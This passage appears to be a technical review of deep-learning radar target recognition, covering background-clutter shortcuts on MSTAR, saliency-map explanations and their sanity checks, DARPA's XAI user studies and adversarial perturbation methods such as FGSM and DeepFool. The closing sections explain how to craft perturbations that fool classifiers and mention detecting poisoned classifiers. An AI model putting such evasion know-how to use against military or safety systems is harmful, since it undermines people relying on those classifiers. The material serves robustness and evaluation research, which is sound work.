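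Removing the vehicle from the images before training shows how much information the ground contains. F. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this in 2018 and got more than 40% of the labels right. Shaya's larger network reached 73.3% on a thin frame of ground. It did only slightly better (74.9%) when the blank square covering the vehicle was two-thirds as wide, so the useful information was spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network with no previous training reached 39.9% on a frame only eight pixels wide. Shaya adjusted the contrast of each image using only the visible pixels, so the hidden vehicle could not affect the brightness of the frame.

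Another way is to train a network on whole images and hide regions only during the test, which shows which regions that particular network uses. The accuracy of Belloni and colleagues' network dropped from 98% to 27% when they blacked out the target, and to 33% when they blacked out the clutter. Results varied greatly between vehicles. From the target alone, the network recognised 99% of the images of the ZSU-234 air defence vehicle. From the clutter alone, it recognised 70% of the images of the BTR-70 armoured carrier and 97% of those of the ZIL-131 truck. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may have labelled any uncertain image as the truck.

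Hiding regions to see what a network relies on can mislead, because a partly black image is unlike anything in the training set. Accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the hidden region was necessary. With only the target visible, Belloni and colleagues' network got 34% right. Shaya trained a network on images in which everything outside a square around the vehicle was blank, and it got 98.5% right. So the vehicle and the ground right next to it contain nearly all the information a network needs for the standard test, but a network trained on whole images doesn't necessarily learn to classify from those alone.

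### Dividing the score between target, shadow and clutter

Hiding one region at a time can also mislead, because the effect depends on which other regions are visible. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They treated the target, the shadow and the clutter as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

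Three regions give eight combinations, from a fully hidden image to a complete one. The analyst first records the network's output, *v*, for each combination. The next step is to imagine revealing the regions one by one, which can happen in six orders, and to note how much the output rises when each region appears. A region's Shapley value is its average rise over the six orders. As a formula, the value of region *i* is

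*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (2 − |*S*|)! / 3!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over the possible sets of other regions already visible and |*S*| is the number of regions in the set. The weight is 1/3 when *S* contains neither or both of the other regions, and 1/6 when it contains one.

Belloni and colleagues measured accuracy for every combination except the fully hidden image. They did not calculate Shapley values, but their figures can be used to illustrate the calculation. A network gives every fully hidden image the same label, so it would be right about 10% of the time. The calculation for clutter is as follows.

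| Regions already visible | Accuracy without clutter | Accuracy with clutter | Rise | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23% | 13 | 2 |
| Target | 34% | 65% | 31 | 1 |
| Shadow | 16% | 27% | 11 | 1 |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 98% | 65 | 2 |

The average rise for clutter is (2 × 13 + 31 + 11 + 2 × 65) / 6 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88, the difference between 98% and 10%, so clutter's share is 33/88, or about 38%.

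Li and colleagues used the network's raw score for the correct class instead of accuracy, and looked at how the network fitted its training images. They filled hidden regions with random noise because a black patch would look like a shadow. They tested eight networks and averaged five runs for each. Clutter's share for A-ConvNet was 36%, close to the 38% in the example, but the methods differ so much that the agreement means little.

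ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks, 98.2%, but it also depended most on the ground, with a clutter share of 50%. AM-CNN had the smallest clutter share, 27%, and was only one percentage point less accurate. In four of the networks, clutter contributed more than the target did.

A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early in training, which suggests that the network first learned differences in the background. The vehicle's contribution was negative for the four vehicle types that were dimmest relative to the ground, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise would on average have raised the score for the correct answer.

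Li and colleagues suspected this relative brightness was one of the clues. They measured it in decibels as 20 log₁₀(*m*ₜ/*m*𝒸), where *m*ₜ and *m*𝒸 are the average pixel values of the target and the clutter. They then brightened or dimmed the clutter in each image so that the ratio was a random number between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the vehicle type. This removed the brightness clue but left the ground's texture unchanged. Clutter's share fell, which supports their explanation. The largest networks still made heavy use of clutter, presumably because they had memorised its texture.

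These shares are estimates that depend on what the analyst puts in the hidden regions and where the boundaries lie. Li and colleagues took the boundaries from SARbake, a set of outlines calculated from three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles, and some of those outlines do not fit the radar image. A clutter share of 36% doesn't mean that accuracy would fall by 36% on different ground.

### Is the background legitimate evidence?

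A vehicle's shadow lies outside its outline but still carries information about it. An analyst can work out the vehicle's height from the length of the shadow and the depression angle. Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% on MSTAR using shadows alone, according to Shaya, and Belloni and colleagues' network recognised 80% of the bulldozer images from the shadow. The shadow is therefore worth keeping, and worth counting separately from clutter, as Li and colleagues did.

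Clutter can also contain information about the vehicle. Some radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and their longer path makes the echo appear further away, sometimes outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues note that these multipath echoes reveal something about the vehicle's three-dimensional structure, so part of the clutter share may be legitimate.

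Multipath probably explains little of Shaya's result on MSTAR. The blank square was 96 pixels wide, while the vehicles measure about 40 pixels according to Dong and colleagues, so most multipath echoes would fall inside the square. Shadows are harder to rule out. At 15° depression, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of about 2.5/tan 15° = 9 metres, roughly the length of the vehicle, so the ends of some shadows may have reached the frame and helped the network.

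A network that relies on the vehicle itself should also recognise it on different ground. Peng and colleagues cut each vehicle and its shadow out of the test image and placed them on other ground recorded by the same radar. The accuracy of six ordinary networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. This test is not conclusive by itself, because the cutting also removed any multipath echoes outside the outline and may have left visible edges.

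Shaya's experiment on the 40 civilian vehicles avoids that problem because the vehicles really stood in the new scenes. A network trained only on the background got 75.6% right in familiar scenes and 6.9% in new ones. Random guessing would get 2.5%, and a network given only the position of the blank square got 5.2%. Little of what the network had learned from the background worked in new scenes. The shadows might still have been useful if the network had learned to interpret them, but it could reach a high training score without doing so.

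A vehicle's surroundings can also help identify it. A bulldozer is more likely to be on a building site than in a wood, and in Bayes' rule that belongs in the odds before the measurement. Engineers can reasonably use such a pattern if it holds where the classifier will operate. But the link between a vehicle and one patch of grass does not hold anywhere else, and an opponent can choose where to put a vehicle. Engineers who want to use context would do better to enter it as separate odds, which an analyst can inspect and change, than to mix it with the evidence from the vehicle.

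### Masking, replacing and penalising

The most direct remedy is to mask the background during both training and use. Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2% this way. Peng and colleagues tried it with a network called ResNet18 and found that the result depended on how the outlines were drawn. With SARbake's outlines, changing the clutter had no effect, as expected. But SARbake's outlines come from a computer model of the vehicle, so an analyst must already know which vehicle is in the image, which is what the classifier is meant to determine. With automatically drawn outlines, ResNet18 lost 41 points when the clutter changed.

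| ResNet18 training | Accuracy on original images | Loss with new clutter | Loss with brighter clutter (3 decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 56.7 points | 51.0 points |
| Masks from computer models | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic masks | 95.2% | 40.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Replacement and penalty | 97.1% | 1.1 points | 17.5 points |

The last row is Peng and colleagues' own method, which needs outlines only during training, when the vehicle type is known. It makes a second version of each training image by replacing the clutter with random noise or, less often, with a blank. The network has to classify both versions correctly, and pays a penalty if it represents them differently. The total loss is

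½ [*L*(original) + *L*(altered)] + *λD*,

where *L* is the ordinary classification loss, *D* measures the difference between the network's internal features for the two versions, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A feature that responds to grass changes when the grass disappears, so it increases *D*, and training weakens it. *D* gives extra weight to the features that change most.

Across the six networks, clutter's Shapley share fell from 24–44% to 5–9%. New clutter now lowered accuracy by less than five points, while accuracy on the original images dropped by at most 1.3 points. For ResNet18, adding the penalty improved accuracy on new clutter by just over four points compared with replacement alone, so replacement presumably accounted for most of the improvement. Making the clutter about 1.4 times as bright (3 decibels) still lowered one network's accuracy by 21.5 points. All the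 new clutter also came from MSTAR's own radar, which makes this an easier test than a different country or sensor. Peng and colleagues are also concerned that a network that concentrates on the target may be more vulnerable to interference with the target itself.

Dong and colleagues tried to penalise the use of background without relying on outlines. They added a second network that learns a weight for each internal feature, hoping the weights would favour features of the vehicle. Accuracy on the standard test rose from 98.4% to 99.2% for A-ConvNet and from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16. VGG16 also improved from 96.4% to 98.4% at 30° depression and from 90.9% to 94.0% on the other T-72 tanks.

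These gains are weak evidence that the networks relied less on the background. The term added to the loss is another classification loss, and it does not identify which pixels belong to the vehicle. The second network could reduce it by favouring features of the grass, as long as grass predicts the label. Grass does predict the label on the standard test, so relying more on it would also raise the score. Swapping the clutter, as Peng and colleagues did, would have shown whether the networks relied on the background less or more, but Dong and colleagues report no such test.

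### Networks trained on radar images from the start

In 2025, researchers were still looking for ways to do without outlines. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes a network that learns to separate its target features from its clutter features without reference masks.

Early training on radar images apparently strengthened the shortcut in one comparison, although the hope was that it would make networks rely more on the vehicle. Several networks in these studies, including Belloni and colleagues' AlexNet, started from weights that others had trained on photographs. SARATR-X, published in 2025, instead learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. Shaya compared it with ConvNeXt-Small, which had learned from photographs first. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed,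 SARATR-X still scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for ConvNeXt-Small. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that filling in hidden parts teaches a network a lot about the texture of the ground.

On the civilian vehicles in new scenes, SARATR-X got 16.8% right and ConvNeXt-Small got 22.8%. In the official results for that collection, SARATR-X's type of network did better, with 19.5% against 16.5% for ConvNeXt's, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of training. Neither network is accurate enough for practical use. Blanking out the background raised ConvNeXt-Small's score to 30.8%, close to the best published result for networks using the same type of image, 33.6%. This helped about as much as any published change to the network, but more than two-thirds of the vehicles were still misidentified.

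Shaya recommends that researchers publish two extra scores with every accuracy score, one for the background alone and one for the target alone. Each requires one more training run. In the comparison with SARATR-X, two networks with identical scores on the standard test differed by six points on the background alone.

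## Explaining classifiers to analysts and operators, from 2017

The MSTAR experiments show what a network relies on across a whole test set, but an analyst with a single radar image wants to know why the network labelled this object a tank, and whether to trust that label. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to answer these questions, most often with saliency maps. In user studies, these maps have been fairly useful to people looking for faults in a classifier, but much less useful to people deciding what an image shows.

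### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, started a four-year explainable AI (XAI) programme in May 2017. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted users to understand a system's reasons, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it would behave in future. The intended users were people who depend on the output, such as an intelligence analyst choosing which of the software's recommendations to pursue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions such a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

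Eleven teams developed methods of three kinds:

- Deep explanation modifies a neural network, or adds a second one, so that its internal features match things people can name. One team linked individual units of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the software could list them as reasons for the label "bicycle".
- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow, such as a set of rules or a causal diagram.
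- Model induction leaves the classifier as it is. Software varies the input, records the output and fits a simpler model to the results.

DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It illustrated this with a graph that put neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, but the graph contained no measurements.

A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation and how to measure its effects. Gunning and Aha argue that this requires experiments with people, because an explanation is only effective if it helps somebody. The experimenters planned to compare people who received full, partial or no explanations, and people who used an ordinary system without explanations. They would measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and whether people trusted the system at the right times. The test problems that Gunning and Aha list for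 the first phase included simulated driving, video games and questions about photographs, but none involved radar or infrared recognition.

### What the programme's user studies found

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Turek, reports that about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies by 2021. About 85% of them did so without supervision, for example through a crowdsourcing website. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings.

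Understanding a classifier does not guarantee that a person will do the task well. Turek describes a study in which radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition.

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a team led by Charles River Analytics, a US research company, had participants fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II and choose when to hand some of their soldiers to an AI. The researchers had designed the AI to fail in about a third of the battles, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and an odd number of soldiers. After studying explanations of the AI, participants made better choices about when to use it. Some also moved their own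 soldiers to lure enemies out of the quarter where it failed. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

This is good evidence that people can learn a classifier's weak points, but the conditions were favourable. The failures followed short rules that the researchers had written, and a network's own errors may not follow any short rule. Participants also studied the explanations in a replay after the battle, with a tutorial from the experimenter. The team had ruled out explanations during play because the AI was too complex. In pilot tests, some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

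The same team had earlier failed to explain a network that played the video game Amidar about as well as a person. The network seemed to dodge enemies, so the team expected it to move differently without them. Its responses to such changes made no sense, and its score collapsed even when the researchers removed all the enemies. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and Druce and colleagues concluded that its actions had no meaningful explanation. A network that has memorised the grass under each vehicle presents a similar problem, because an accurate explanation of the labels it assigns would have little to do with the vehicles.

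Researchers also disagree about how to measure people's understanding of an AI. They often ask people to predict what it will do, but Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in a study with 69 participants, warn that the traditional ways of scoring those predictions can mislead.

### Two ways to make a saliency map

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the most popular method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It uses the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly.

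1. Run the image through the network and keep the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Each filter *k* in that layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which are large where its pattern appears.
2. Choose a class, such as "tank", and calculate the gradient of its score with respect to every number in every grid.
3. Average the gradients over each grid. The result, *w*ₖ, is positive if the filter's pattern raises the score for "tank" and negative if it lowers it.
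4. Add up the grids with these weights and replace negative totals with zero:

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

Suppose one filter outputs 4 at some position and has a weight of 0.5, while another outputs 2 there and has a weight of −0.25. The map's value at that position is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5.

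Grad-CAM estimates the importance of a whole feature from the effect of a tiny change in it. This estimate can be too low when the network's confidence is already very high, because a small change in a feature it depends on may hardly affect its output. The method also gives each filter a single weight for the entire image, and it requires access to the network's internals.

Random masking only requires the network's output. Software makes many copies of the image, hides a different random set of patches in each, and runs them all through the network. In the best-known version, RISE, from 2018, a pixel's importance is roughly the average score for the chosen class over the copies in which that pixel was visible:

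importance(pixel) = Σ *f*(*x* with mask *n*) *m*ₙ(pixel) / Σ *m*ₙ(pixel),

where *m*ₙ is 1 if mask *n* leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it. A smooth map can take thousands of runs, whereas Grad-CAM needs one pass forwards through the network and one back.

A small example shows how to read the result. Suppose the score for "tank" is 0.9 when only the vehicle is visible, 0.3 when only the grass is, 0.95 with both and 0.1 with neither. The vehicle's importance is (0.9 + 0.95)/2 = 0.93 and the grass gets (0.3 + 0.95)/2 = 0.63. The grass seems to matter a good deal, but the average score with the grass hidden is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, so revealing it adds only 0.13. Revealing the vehicle adds 0.73. The differences between pixels therefore mean more than the values themselves. (Shapley values are built from such differences.)

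Masking assumes that the network responds sensibly to images with holes in them. The MSTAR experiments showed why this is doubtful for radar images.

### Why radar images are harder to read

When a coloured patch on a photograph marks what the network relied on, anybody can see whether it covers a tank's gun or the tree behind it. A radar image shows bright points where corners and edges reflect the beam. Few of them resemble parts of a vehicle, and they change with the viewing angle, so an analyst who sees that the network relied on one point still has to work out what produced it.

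Grad-CAM produces coarse maps. ResNet-18, a common network, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to 7 × 7 positions in its last convolutional layer. An MSTAR image is 128 pixels wide before engineers enlarge it to fit, so each position is about 18 original pixels across. A vehicle about 40 pixels long spans two or three positions. The map can show whether the network relied on the vehicle or on distant clutter, but it can't separate the turret from the hull.

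A highlighted patch of ground beside the vehicle could mean that the classifier is relying on the background as a shortcut, or the patch could contain a multipath echo from the vehicle. Range profiles are even harder to interpret, because a highlighted peak could come from any part of the object at that distance.

### Does the map depend on the network?

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

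The second test compared the maps from two networks, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other on the same images with their labels shuffled. The second network was trained until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If the two networks' maps are similar, the maps cannot be showing how images relate to their labels.

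Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map to get a sharper picture. The maps from both methods stayed practically the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

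Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the gradients as a blank image fades into the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. When the researchers tested it on a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable in the map after they randomised several blocks of the network, although the map's positive and negative values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues explain that when a method multiplies gradients by the input, the shape of the input dominates the map, especially in images that are mostly empty. Many radar images show a few very bright points against much darker ground, so such a method would probably mark the bright points whatever the network had learned.

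The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is awkward because people had found its maps persuasive. The developers' shorter paper with the same main title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users pick the better of two networks that had made identical predictions. This doesn't strictly contradict the later failure, since the users compared two trained networks, while the randomisation tests compared trained networks with randomised ones. But the tests show that a persuasive map can persist after the network it is meant to explain has been randomised. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that methods that failed the randomisation tests had done well on other measures of quality.

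*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation. It argues that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will mark that object, even if the network has learned nothing. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew in advance which object each map should mark. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it marked the correct object for each network and produced a different map for a random network.

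This objection matters for MSTAR because nearly every image has one vehicle in the middle, so a map that marks the middle proves little. The networks that Shaya trained with the vehicle blanked out would make a better test, because they can only have learned from the ground.

Researchers have continued to use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first test to a network designed to be interpretable. The network's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong part of the image.

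### Networks built to be interpretable

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, engineers can build one whose reasons are visible. For radar, they usually start from scattering centres, the points on an object that produce the strongest echoes. At high frequencies, the echo from a whole vehicle is approximately the sum of the echoes from these points:

*E*(*f*, *φ*) = Σ *A*ᵢ (*f*/*f*₀)^*α*ᵢ *P*ᵢ(*f*, *φ*).

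Here *f* is the frequency, *f*₀ the middle of the radar's band, *φ* the viewing angle and *A*ᵢ the strength of point *i*. *P*ᵢ combines the effects of the point's position, length and orientation. The exponent *α*ᵢ describes how the echo changes with frequency, and together with the length it indicates a shape. An exponent of 1 indicates a corner where three surfaces meet if the point has no length, or two surfaces meeting along a line if it has some. A sphere has an exponent of 0.

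Many networks take scattering centres as an extra input alongside the image. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, object that the network's internal features remain as obscure as before. Their own method starts by fitting scattering centres to each radar image, sorting them into groups, usually six, and making a separate image from each group. An ordinary network extracts features from the full image and from the six group images. In the first stage of the decomposition, further layers peel off six parts of the full image's features, and training pushes each part to resemble the features of one group. The second stage uses matrix factorisation to separate the parts more cleanly. A single layer of weights then produces the label, in the form

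score for a class = Σ (component *i*) × (weight of component *i* for that class).

An analyst can read off how much each component counted towards "tank" and how much it counted towards "truck".

| Collection | Classes | Training images per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10 vehicles | 220 | 99.96% |
| MSTAR | 10 vehicles | 10 | 92.3% |
| SAR-AIRcraft | 6 aircraft | 150 | 90.7% |
| OpenSARShip | 6 ships | 200 | 85.1% |
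| FUSAR-Ship | 5 ships | 100 | 78.2% |

These scores count against DARPA's assumption that explainable methods must be less accurate. An earlier network that used scattering centres as an extra input also reached 99.96% on MSTAR with all the training data, but only 88.0% with ten images per class. On the six ship types in OpenSARShip, the best rival method in the comparison reached 56.7%. Despite its 85.1% score, the method misidentified all 165 general cargo ships in the test and got only 31% of the fishing boats right.

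The evidence that the method is interpretable is weaker. Wang, Xu and colleagues showed that the decomposition reproduces the network's features with little error, and that different vehicles have different weights. They did not ask analysts to use the explanations, and they report no test with new backgrounds. When there are six groups, the final layer receives seven sets of numbers. The seventh appears to be what remains after the software removes the groups, in which case clutter could still influence the label through it. The groups may not correspond to shapes either, because one of the two ways of forming them clusters points with similar parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that other independent components could replace scattering centres in their method, so its accuracy does not show that the network uses corners and edges to classify vehicles.

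MSTAR's narrow bandwidth also limits the method. The radar has a bandwidth of about 600 MHz at a frequency of roughly 10 GHz, so *f* changes by only 6% across the band. Over that range, the echo of a point with an exponent of 1 grows by about 6%, and that of a point with an exponent of 0.5 by about 3%. Noise could easily hide the difference, causing the software to assign the wrong shape to a point. Fitting the points also takes time, and Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that doing it in real time remains a challenge.

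### Who benefits

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect in at least one condition or measure. A single study could report all three. The results depended heavily on the participants' task.

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
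|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in a classifier | Most consistent benefits |
| Understanding why a classifier confuses similar classes | No benefit |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying specialist images, as an expert | Usually no benefit |
| Learning to tell similar classes apart | Consistent benefits |

Developers have the strongest case for using saliency maps. In interviews, professional developers said the maps helped them notice when a network relied on the wrong part of an image. Heiligers and Huizing used maps in the same way on MSTAR. DARPA's programme also developed a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make errors when a certain pattern appears. Turek reports that people using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020.

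Developers can still be misled. Müller describes experiments in which people had to decide whether to recommend a classifier for sale. Maps made them more sceptical of classifiers that had learned a shortcut, but not of classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data or given out-of-distribution inputs. In those two cases, people tended to ignore the map and judge by the label. Some developers stopped looking for faults once a few maps had shown them one plausible fault.

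In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its errors, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, which agrees with Turek's finding. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. An operator's task is usually about the image, so maps tend not to help analysts and operators when the AI is wrong and they need it. In the reviewed study closest to military target recognition, experts classified sonar images of mines, and the maps did not make them more accurate. Müller also cites that study among those in which explanations slowed people down or overloaded them. None of the reviewed studies that used specialist images involved radar, and fewer than one in ten of all the studies recruited experts in the subject of the images.

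Maps can also lead people to trust a classifier more than its accuracy warrants. In several studies, people shown maps agreed with the AI more often but were no more accurate. One study found that maps made people agree more with uncertain predictions and less with confident ones. In another, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

When analysts agree with a classifier slightly more often, their overall accuracy can rise even as they approve more false targets. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as tanks and is right about 900 of them. Without maps, an analyst accepts 850 of the correct labels and 50 of the wrong ones. With maps, the analyst trusts the classifier more and accepts 880 correct labels and 70 wrong ones. The analyst's overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91% because the analyst misses 30 fewer tanks. But the analyst also approves 20 more targets that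 are not tanks, and some of them may be civilian trucks.

Time is another constraint. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) suggests that a drone which explains itself may be slower, because it has to interact with a user, but more likely to succeed. That may suit an analyst with an hour to spare, but a Patriot crew with about a minute would hardly have time for it. A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes one study in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them only the score. In another study it describes, with 72 participants, scores made people's trust follow the AI's confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate. Scores also mislead if the classifier is badly calibrated.

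Operators may gain more from explanations before or after an engagement than during one. Maps consistently helped people who were learning to distinguish similar classes, and the StarCraft players learned the AI's weaknesses from replays. A crew trained this way would know in advance which labels to doubt. Druce and colleagues add that a simpler, more predictable AI may be a better partner than a more capable one that people can't anticipate.

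MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes an Air Force-funded project and states that "current explanation techniques tend to be untrustworthy". It gives no figures. The randomisation tests and the studies of over-agreement support the claim for explanations shown to operators, but it is too broad to apply to Grad-CAM as a tool for finding shortcuts. The project's researchers are working on ways to detect when an AI fails, on spurious correlations in training data, and on interfaces that people can interpret. They are also helping to develop an open-source toolbox for explanation and debugging, much as DARPA's programme produced software that became part of the XAITK toolkit. The laboratory's published case studies cover synthetic weather-radar maps for flight planning, medical images and cyber security, but not target recognition.

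## Deliberate perturbations of radar signals, from 2018

Grad-CAM uses a network's gradients to estimate which parts of an image raised the score for "tank". An attacker can use gradients to find small changes to the image that lower that score. Researchers had been fooling image classifiers this way since 2013. In 2018 a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied the technique to simulated radar signals and tried to train a classifier to withstand it. By their measure, the best method made the classifier about 11% harder to fool, though the difference may be due to chance.

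### Small changes that add up

Take an input *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, define an adversarial perturbation as a change *r* for which

‖*r*‖ < *ε* and *f*(*x* + *r*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The bars stand for the size of the change, and *ε* is a limit that the researcher chooses. Two common measures of size are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 1.

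The limit is meant to ensure that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to tiny changes within the limit as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier that resists them may still fail under a larger change or one of a different kind.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which calculates a perturbation in a single step:

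*r* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here *L* is the training loss and *y* is the correct class. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ*L* measures how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method brightens the pixels where that would raise the loss and dims the others, all by the same amount *ε*.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter by using the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The perturbation changes the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose an image has 160 × 160 = 25,600 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and *ε* is 0.001. The score changes by 0.001 × 0.01 × 25,600 = 0.256. If the signs of the pixel changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be only 0.0016, or 1/160 as large.

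Accuracy under noise is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness, and training on noise gives little protection against deliberate perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network on images of handwritten digits with *ε* at a quarter of the brightness range. It misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Two networks trained on randomly altered images did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

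Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this simple classifier. The success of a one-step method on many networks supports this, as does the 99.9% error rate of a very simple classifier on the same digits. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the loss behaves this simply only close to the original image, so the explanation is incomplete when larger changes are possible.

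### Measuring the distance to an error

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the fast gradient sign method was not designed to find the smallest perturbation. Researchers who want to compare classifiers need an estimate of that perturbation. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed a way to estimate it.

Their method starts from a classifier with two classes and the score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, whose sign determines the label. The boundary between the classes is where the score is zero. The shortest route to it is

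*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²,

which has length |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖. For an image with just two pixels, let *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *x* = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, and the length of *w* is 5, so the boundary is at a distance of 1. The perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the image to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is exactly zero. Any further step changes the label.

A neural network's boundary is curved. DeepFool replaces it with a straight one that matches the network's gradient at the current point, moves there, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. If there are several classes, it heads for the nearest boundary each time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually took fewer than three steps. Their robustness measure is the average of

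‖*r*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x*‖

over the test images, where *r*(*x*) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds. A value of 0.02 means that an average change of 2% of the image's size, in the Euclidean norm, is enough to cause an error.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, DeepFool gave a robustness of 0.0019. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got 0.047 with the fast gradient sign method, using the smallest *ε* that fooled the network on 90% of the images. The network looked 25 times as robust because this attack was less efficient. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either, so its values are upper limits on robustness.

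### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit:

(1/*n*) Σ max *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *r*), *y*ᵢ), with the maximum taken over all *r* such that ‖*r*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Training alternates between an attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and an optimisation step, which adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. If the maximum loss were close to zero for every image, no perturbation within the limit could fool the network on those images. But researchers can't calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so they use an attack to estimate it. Training with a weak attack can produce a network that resists only that attack.

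In early work, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both original images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. It misclassified 17.9% of the altered images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinarily trained network. Its average confidence in those errors was still 81.4%.

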